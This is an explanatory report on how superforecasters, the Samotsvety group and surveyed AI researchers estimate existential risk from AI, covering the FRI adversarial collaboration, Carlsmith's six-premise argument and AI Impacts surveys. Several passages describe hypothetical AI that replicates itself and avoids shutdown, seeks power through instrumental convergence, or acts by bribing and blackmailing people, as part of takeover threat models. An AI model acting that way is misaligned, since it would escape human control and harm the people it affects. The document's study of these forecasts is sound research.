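Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

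### How much a question is worth

If the camps disagreed mainly about what AI would be like by 2030, learning the facts in 2030 should narrow their disagreement. To test this, FRI needed to measure how much an answer would matter to a forecaster. People who discuss AI risk often use "crux" for any event that would change their minds, however unlikely. FRI wanted to weight the size of the change by the event's probability.

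Value of information is the amount by which learning the answer to a question should change one person's forecast, on average. Suppose someone's forecast of catastrophe is *u*, and they think a crux event has probability *c*. Their forecast would become *u*₁ if the event happened and *u*₀ if it did not. FRI measures the change from an old forecast *q* to a new forecast *p* with a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

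*K*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is how much better a forecaster should expect to score by reporting *p* instead of *q*, if *p* is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The value of information averages this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = *c* × *K*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *K*(*u*₀, *u*)

FRI gives the example of a concerned participant with a forecast of 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the forecast drops to 6.2%. If it does not, the forecast has to rise to 29.7%, because the two results must average out to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). FRI asked participants only for the first conditional forecast and worked out the second in this way. With logarithms to base 10, the large change has a *K* of 0.0536 and the small one has a *K* of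 0.0025, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

The number is hard to interpret on its own, so FRI compares it with the value of a perfect question, one that reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, a perfect question has a value of 0.244, and this crux has about 5% of that value. When FRI chose the best question for each participant, the median value was 5.3% of a perfect question's in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

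The table shows some of the questions about events by 2030. The last two columns give the group's median value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | Value, skeptics | Value, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% | 0% | 0.48% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.29% |
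| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| US requires testing of AI before deployment | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
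| Tournament superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |

The two camps disagreed widely about some developments by 2030, such as regulation and whether AI would show dangerous abilities. But many of the answers would hardly change most participants' forecasts for 2100. Six questions, including those about economic growth and compulsory testing, had no value for updating that forecast for the median person in either group. The skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve a famous mathematical problem than the concerned group did, but the median skeptic would not have worried more if it had.

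Some of these low values are unavoidable. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% would contradict themselves by seeing more than a 10% chance that their forecast will be 1% or higher in 2030, because their average expected future forecast would then be higher than their present one. What happens between 2030 and 2100 would also remain unknown, whatever the answers turn out to be. FRI asked about one question at a time, so the study does not show how much several surprises together would change anyone's forecast.

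The values are also rough. They come from at most 11 people per group, many from ten-minute forecasts, and the order of most questions could be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two camps' top questions did not overlap, apart from the question about peers changing their minds. That is true of the ranking by absolute value, but in the ranking by share of the maximum, the question about evaluators comes second for the skeptics and near the top for the concerned group.

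### Each camp would follow its own peers

For each camp, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median AI risk forecast among superforecasters from the 2022 tournament reached 5%, the median skeptic in this study would move to an estimate of 1%. The concerned group's question was about five researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) who work on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If at least three of them halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%.

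Neither camp trusted the other's authorities as much as its own. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not have changed their forecast and two would have become less worried. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they could not convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later. The concerned group gave the superforecasters some weight, but much less than it gave the researchers.

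Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though simple deference is also possible. Participants would infer that something alarming had probably happened if people whose reasoning they trust became alarmed by 2030, but would suspect that people whose reasoning they distrust might just have made another mistake. On this reading, the camps disagree both about AI and about who reasons well.

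### The question that would bring them closest

To measure whether an answer would bring two people together, FRI used a second quantity, the value of discrimination. It is the amount by which learning the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts, and it is negative if the gap should widen. For two people with forecasts *a* and *b*, FRI measures the disagreement in both directions and adds the results:

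*D*(*a*, *b*) = *K*(*a*, *b*) + *K*(*b*, *a*)

The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known:

VOD = *D*(*a*, *b*) − [*m* × *D*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *m*) × *D*(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

Here *m* is a joint probability for the crux event, which FRI obtains by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

In FRI's example of a nearly perfect case, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. But Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so finding out whether it happens would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

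No real question came close to this. The best one was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. FRI paired every skeptic with every concerned participant. In 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question would narrow the disagreement more than any other question about events by 2030.

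The middle pair on FRI's measure are a skeptic FRI calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe follow.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake puts the chance that evaluators will find these abilities at 15%, and Yael puts it at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a joint probability of 22.2%. On FRI's measure, their disagreement is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 after a positive finding and fall to 0.401 after a negative one, so the expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, just over 5% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a 5.35% reduction. Averaging the two gaps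 in the table directly gives about 21.7, a fall of one percentage point.

A positive finding would push this pair further apart in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing, because Yael would become less worried. The same is roughly true of the two camps. Without a positive finding, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 22.8%. With one, the median skeptic would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic sees only a 1% chance of such a finding. That rise would be less than one percentage point, but if the concerned group stayed at 25%, its odds would go from 333 times the skeptics' to 33 times.

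The expected narrowing also depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael's give no reduction in disagreement on average, because a 31.5% chance that Yael's forecast rises to 30.5% exactly offsets a 68.5% chance that it falls to 19.4%. Replacing Yael's 31.5% with Blake's 15% gives a reduction of almost 10%, because Blake thinks it more likely than Yael does that the danger won't appear in that time, which would lower Yael's forecast. FRI's 5% is a compromise between these two expectations.

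Other pairs would react differently. A concerned participant called Riley gives the finding a 55% chance, and a skeptic called Flint gives it 1%. Learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. It would make no difference to some pairs and would move a few further apart. Members of the concerned group disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others thought it would be reassuring that evaluators could catch such abilities in time, or that governments would respond.

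### Questions that would drive them apart

The question about the five alignment researchers would widen the disagreement most. Riley puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and would go to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, or to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic, forecasts 0.0000001% and would keep that forecast either way. Both think the researchers are unlikely to halve their estimates, so Riley will most likely become slightly more worried. On FRI's measure, their disagreement should grow by about 10%.

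The real camps also disagreed about explosive growth, the question that was so useful for Alice and Bob. FRI asked how likely it was that the economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and the highest skeptic forecast (11.2%) was below the lowest concerned one (15%). If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain very powerful AI. Others thought people would need to have AI well under control to get so much useful work out of it. Much of the public argument about AI and growth is about whether such a boom will happen, but these forecasts suggest that people who agree on that could still disagree about the danger.

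All of these results rest on people's guesses about how they would react, and the study contains some evidence that such guesses are unreliable. FRI asked twice about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. In hour-long forecasts, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several lowered theirs during the study because of policy news.

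Participants who associated regulation with higher risk may have thought that governments would regulate only after something had gone wrong, rather than that regulation is harmful. Most participants seem to have reasoned this way, treating each event as a clue about what the world would be like in 2030. Their answers are therefore of little use for judging which policies would make AI safer.

### The longer run

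The two groups agreed more when FRI asked about later dates and a wider range of harms. Both thought "powerful AI" would probably arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI then asked how likely it was that at least one of a set of bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. The set included extinction caused by AI (through human misuse or otherwise), a fall of more than half in the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median forecast was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group.

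| Period in which a bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they do not add up exactly.) The concerned group expects nearly all of the danger to come this century and thinks the worst will be over if humanity survives it. The skeptics expect the danger to be more spread out, at about 0.1% a year until 2200 and about a quarter of that afterwards.

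The two groups agreed less than the totals suggest. Someone who expects extinction in 2050 and someone who expects widespread misery in 2700 can both answer 40%. The groups remained far apart on extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median was 12% for an AI causing extinction intentionally and 3% for one doing so unintentionally, while the skeptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. The skeptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that badly damage well-being, at 4% against 2%. It is also doubtful that anyone can say much about the year 3000. Still, the survey shows that the skeptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. Several of them objected to being called skeptics, and one considered even a 1% risk high.

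The two groups' timelines differed most on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

Because the skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100, FRI held follow-up calls with three of them to ask about the extra 350 years. They expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought that physical skill would take much longer to develop than intellectual skill, and that an AI would need physical skill to control resources. Some doubted that AI could learn enough from text alone. The skeptics also gave a median chance of 20.4% that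 people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% from the concerned group. The concerned participants replied that an AI could act without robots, through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people, and that AI as capable as a human researcher would soon speed up its own improvement.

The camps also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have. Skeptics thought that only a small fraction of possible goals require killing everyone. They pointed out that violence takes effort and is risky, which is why predators choose their fights carefully, and that an AI trained on human writing would probably absorb human values. The concerned group cited instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve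 the goal. One member of this group, called Stella, also argued that someone will eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and that another AI kept safe only by restrictions on what it can do may be too restricted to stop it. Skeptics accepted that such things were possible, but wanted to see real examples before calling them likely.

### Two ways of starting the argument

Some of the disagreement seems to be about how to forecast unprecedented events. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that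 AI would kill everyone or that people would continue to live safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. The choice of method can produce almost the whole gap between their forecasts. If five things must go wrong and each has a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If five things must go right and each has a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they are close to the two camps' medians, and neither set of steps looks unreasonable. Both calculations assume that the steps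 are independent, but a society that handles one danger badly will probably handle the next one badly too.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics distrusted such arguments for forecasting. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the style of argument followed from the position, because people who expect a break with the past need several steps to explain why, while those who expect continuity can point to the past.

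The first commenter accepted this explanation but did not think it helped the concerned camp, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. He also thought that the failure to persuade the skeptics was itself strong evidence. The skeptics, he argued, had good forecasting records and little to lose by moving to 2% or 3%, whereas AI safety researchers have a motive to believe they are right, since that would make them among the most important people in history. This argument has some force, but FRI had picked the skeptics partly because they had already heard months of debate and stayed below 1%. Their resistance is therefore weaker evidence about superforecasters in general than that of a random sample would be.

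Rosenberg and colleagues do not claim to know what causes the difference in outlook. They noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails. They wonder whether personality plays a part. They would like to hold a similar debate on another subject with both kinds of forecaster, to see whether the same people trust long arguments there and whether those who do are more or less accurate.

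## Superforecasters who studied the case for AI risk

FRI chose the skeptics in the 2023 study partly because they already doubted the case for AI risk, so they are a poor guide to how other superforecasters would react to it. In two other projects from the same period, forecasters studied the same long report on AI risk. In one, superforecasters reviewed the report and gave a probability for each step of its argument. In the other, a forecasting group called Samotsvety discussed it and published much higher estimates.

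### An argument in six steps

Carlsmith (2021), then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, examined the worry that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Instrumental convergence would often give such a system a reason to seek power. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

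He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them therefore gives the probability that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That was the source of his estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

### What the superforecasters answered

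Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, ran the review. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022. After the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for it with a $231,000 contract.

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report separately in September 2022. Good Judgment classed 10 of them as AI experts and 11 as non-experts. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their forecasts, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the results, including each reviewer's first answers. The September columns below are medians calculated from those first answers, excluding any that were not a single number,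 such as "less than 0.5%".

| Premise, for 2070 | Original report | AI experts, Sept 2022 | Non-experts, Sept 2022 | All, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 89.5% | 82% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 65% | 40% | 58% |
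| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 40% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 15% | 5% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 96.5% | 40% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four gives similar chances of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI seeking power, about 10% using the superforecasters' May medians and 14% using Carlsmith's figures. They disagreed much more about the chance that such a disaster would end with humanity permanently disempowered, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%.

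They also disagreed about the sixth premise, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of ethics and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Someone could think that AI systems will take over and still doubt that this would destroy everything of value in the future. Without the sixth premise, the chance of disempowerment is about 0.5% on the superforecasters' medians and 5.4% on his, a tenfold difference.

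The AI experts were no more worried overall than the other reviewers. They expected building safe systems to be harder, but they were much less inclined to expect a trillion-dollar disaster or to call disempowerment a catastrophe. One AI expert put the overall risk at zero and another at 15%. Five of the 21 reviewers, three of them AI experts, gave at least Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%. With only ten people in one group and 11 in the other, the gap between 0.15% and 0.35% could easily be chance.

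The overall estimates are also less reliable than those for the individual premises. The May medians for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, but the median overall estimate was 1%. In September, the medians for all the reviewers multiplied to 0.9%, but the median overall estimate was 0.3%. These figures need not match, because the reviewer with the median answer on one premise may have an extreme answer on the next. But some reviewers' own answers were inconsistent. For example, the AI expert who put the overall risk at 15% gave answers on the six premises that multiply to 0.4%.

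Splitting a risk into steps may push estimates down. People may forget that the probability of each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, or may be reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. Someone who should give each of six steps 95%, but gives 80%, ends up with an overall estimate of 26% instead of 74%. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks Carlsmith should have framed the problem as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than as avoiding a catastrophe. This is much the same dispute as the one between "default-success" and "default-failure" in the 2023 study.

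Good Judgment also asked a question without the six steps. If AGI exists by 2070, how likely is it that by 2200 humanity will have died out, or had its future potential drastically curtailed, because it lost control of AGI? The superforecasters' median was 6%, and they gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than double the 1% from the six-step question. The later deadline explains some of the difference, and the question's format may explain some too.

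Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written reviews had not persuaded him, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He accepted that he should give their forecasts some weight, since he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him. He also thought that good forecasters' biggest advantage might be in judging how much each consideration matters, a skill that is hard to see in a written argument.

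### Samotsvety

Samotsvety began as a team on INFER, a forecasting site then called Foretell. Its main founders were Lifland, Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin, who also co-wrote Arb's review of forecasters and experts. They invited others with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They also added some strong forecasters they knew socially, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. A few members were also superforecasters.

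In September 2022, 11 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety answered five questions about AI. The group combined their answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds (Samotsvety, 2022). It also published separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group.

| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
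|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if people develop AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |

In the first row, an "earlier catastrophe" is one that happens before anyone builds APS systems. Lifland, who wrote up the results, did not publish the members' reasons because the members didn't have time to write them out. Lifland had expected a lot of skepticism when the group discussed Carlsmith's report, but almost all the members gave disempowerment by 2070 at least a 5% chance.

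Lifland thought the group's figures deserved more weight than a superforecaster aggregate, though he admitted he was biased. A commenter under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Lifland alone had been about as accurate as the combined forecast of all users on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The commenter expected the whole group to do much better. Lifland's record is decent evidence of skill on settled questions but weak evidence about 2100, because the 2022 tournament found almost no link between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

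In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety estimated the chances that various calamities would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Their combined figure was 10% for AI, compared with 23% for war and 22% for natural pandemics. The 10% answered a different question from the group's earlier 25%. A million deaths is about 1/800 of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the period was much shorter, and a takeover might not kill anyone. The six answers on AI ranged from 1% to 40%. The forecaster at 40% gave superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a 40% chance of arriving within the decade, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not. This forecaster also counted wars fought with AI, which others may have left out.

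### Possible reasons for the difference

Comparing Samotsvety's 25% with the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe or 0.38% for extinction exaggerates the disagreement, because an AI could take over without killing large numbers of people. The questions about what follows AGI are much more similar, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked one of them in its survey after the tournament.

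| Forecasters | Outcome, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (78) | Human extinction by 2200, from any cause | 3% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Extinction or drastically curtailed potential by 2200, through loss of control of AGI | 6% |
| Samotsvety, the five | Existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline stated | 23% |
| Samotsvety, all 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline stated | 38% |

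The two sets of superforecasters differ by a factor of two, which could be because Good Judgment's question covered a broader outcome. But Samotsvety's odds are almost ten times those of Good Judgment's superforecasters. The wording of the questions may explain some of this gap, since Samotsvety's covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including ones in which nobody loses control of it. Lifland wrote that these other catastrophes mattered to his forecast and guessed that the same was true for several other members, though he still gave most of the weight to takeovers by misaligned AI. If the others did too, wording explains only a small part of the gap.

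Both groups had studied the argument, so the difference can't be explained by one of them having missed it. Good Judgment's reviewers had read Carlsmith's report and written reviews of it. Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read it, and those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group also went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Both groups gave their first answers in the same month, before ChatGPT came out.

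Samotsvety's members may have spent more time thinking about AI over the years, but nobody published hours for either group. The 2023 study suggests that time alone would not explain the difference, because its skeptics worked for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their forecasts. Technical knowledge doesn't explain much either. About five of Samotsvety's 11 forecasters had some expertise in AI, a similar share to Good Judgment's reviewers. That expertise was sometimes modest. Lifland's, for example, consisted of some undergraduate research and a job applying AI to open-ended reasoning.

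Ties to effective altruism explain more. The conditional forecast was 38% for all 11 members and 23% for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement. Using the lower figure removes about a third of the gap with Good Judgment's superforecasters on a log-odds scale. Those five gave AGI by 2100 a slightly higher chance than the whole group did, so doubt that AGI would come does not explain their lower forecast. The comparison is rough because dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves only three of the five forecasts, and because these members had spent weeks discussing AI risk with the rest of the group. Several had also become more involved in effective altruism since joining the group. Social influence could therefore account for more than a third of the gap, or for less if the same habits of thought lead people both to worry about AI and to join the movement.

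The remaining disagreement may come from who joined each group and whom they talked to. Superforecasters are also a close community, so they could have settled on a shared outlook just as Samotsvety could. The groups are small and self-selected, and their figures are old. Good Judgment's last update was in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, and Samotsvety's 25% estimate is older.

The variation among individuals is at least as striking as the gap between the groups. Samotsvety members' forecasts of takeover range from 3% to 91.5%. That is almost as wide as the range among the AI researchers cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which runs from effectively zero to 99%. Lifland, writing as elifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*, put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. A superforecaster who gave 12% or 15% in Good Judgment's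 review was closer to Samotsvety's combined figure than Samotsvety's most skeptical member was.

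## Surveys of AI researchers and a three-round expert panel

Surveys can reach thousands of people in a single profession, while tournaments and forecasting groups are small and made up of people who chose to spend weeks on forecasting. Survey respondents don't debate anyone or compete for an accuracy prize, so their answers show how much AI researchers disagree before anyone tries to change their minds.

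### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024, according to its leader in the group's *FAQ*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round, which had the most respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They kept the invitations vague about the topic so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be more likely than others to respond. They also offered $50, because a pilot had shown that payment brought in more replies.

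The survey received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The survey team looked for signs that people with particular views had been more likely to respond and found no large effect, though such checks can't show what the other 85% thought.

Most respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other question was directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent saw one of three versions at random.

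| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

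Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On the question about future AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

These researchers are also hard to sort into optimists and pessimists. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, some must hold both views.

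The version with a 100-year deadline is closest to the tournament's question about extinction by 2100, on which the median AI expert gave 3%. The survey's 5% covers a broader outcome, because people could lose power permanently without dying out. The similar figures suggest that the AI experts in the tournament held views close to those of the rest of their field, even though many of them had ties to effective altruism.

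### How wording changed the answers

The medians in the last row of the table are logically inconsistent. Any extinction caused by human inability to control an AI is also caused by an advance in AI, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet its median was twice as high. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 round produced the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Respondents seem to have found a disaster more believable when the question described how it would happen.

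The format of the question about overall effects may also have affected the answers. People gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, but when largely the same people were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the means were between 14% and 19%. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because the question about overall effects told people to assume that very capable machines would exist and because "extremely bad" could include other disasters. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes may have reminded people of the other possibilities.

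Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent. That is fair if the question is whether AI researchers consider the risk negligible, since the median was at least 5% under every wording. But a small change of wording can double AI researchers' median, which matters when comparing them with other professions.

Wording mattered even more when AI Impacts asked for dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. AI Impacts asked other respondents about every *occupation* instead, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of about 70 years. The people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think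 of physical work.

The forecasts even depended on whether respondents estimated years or probabilities. Some saw a probability, such as 50%, and gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would be that likely. Others saw a number of years and gave a probability. The date for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. AI Impacts averages the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

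Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question and reported critics' worry that speculative scenarios distract from present harms, such as discrimination. Naming extinction in a survey prompts people to think about it. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

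Who answers a question can matter more than how it is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that asked people attending an event about AI risk almost the same question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard survey used slightly different wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space and took place more than two years later, but people who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.

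### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the question about future AI advances doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median exaggerates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers, so it can double when a modest number of them move from 5% to 10%. In 2023, slightly fewer than half of the respondents to this question must have answered 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did so across all three versions of the question combined. The mean for the combined versions rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

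Respondents still disagreed widely, with about a quarter giving a probability of at least 25% and almost half giving less than 10%. They also split almost evenly on which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 34% chose faster, 34% slower, and 29% the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

Researchers agreed more on what to do about the risk, with 72% in favor of more AI safety research. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 83% chose substantial or extreme concern for false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers combine how likely respondents think a scenario is with how bad they think it would be, so they can't be converted into probabilities.

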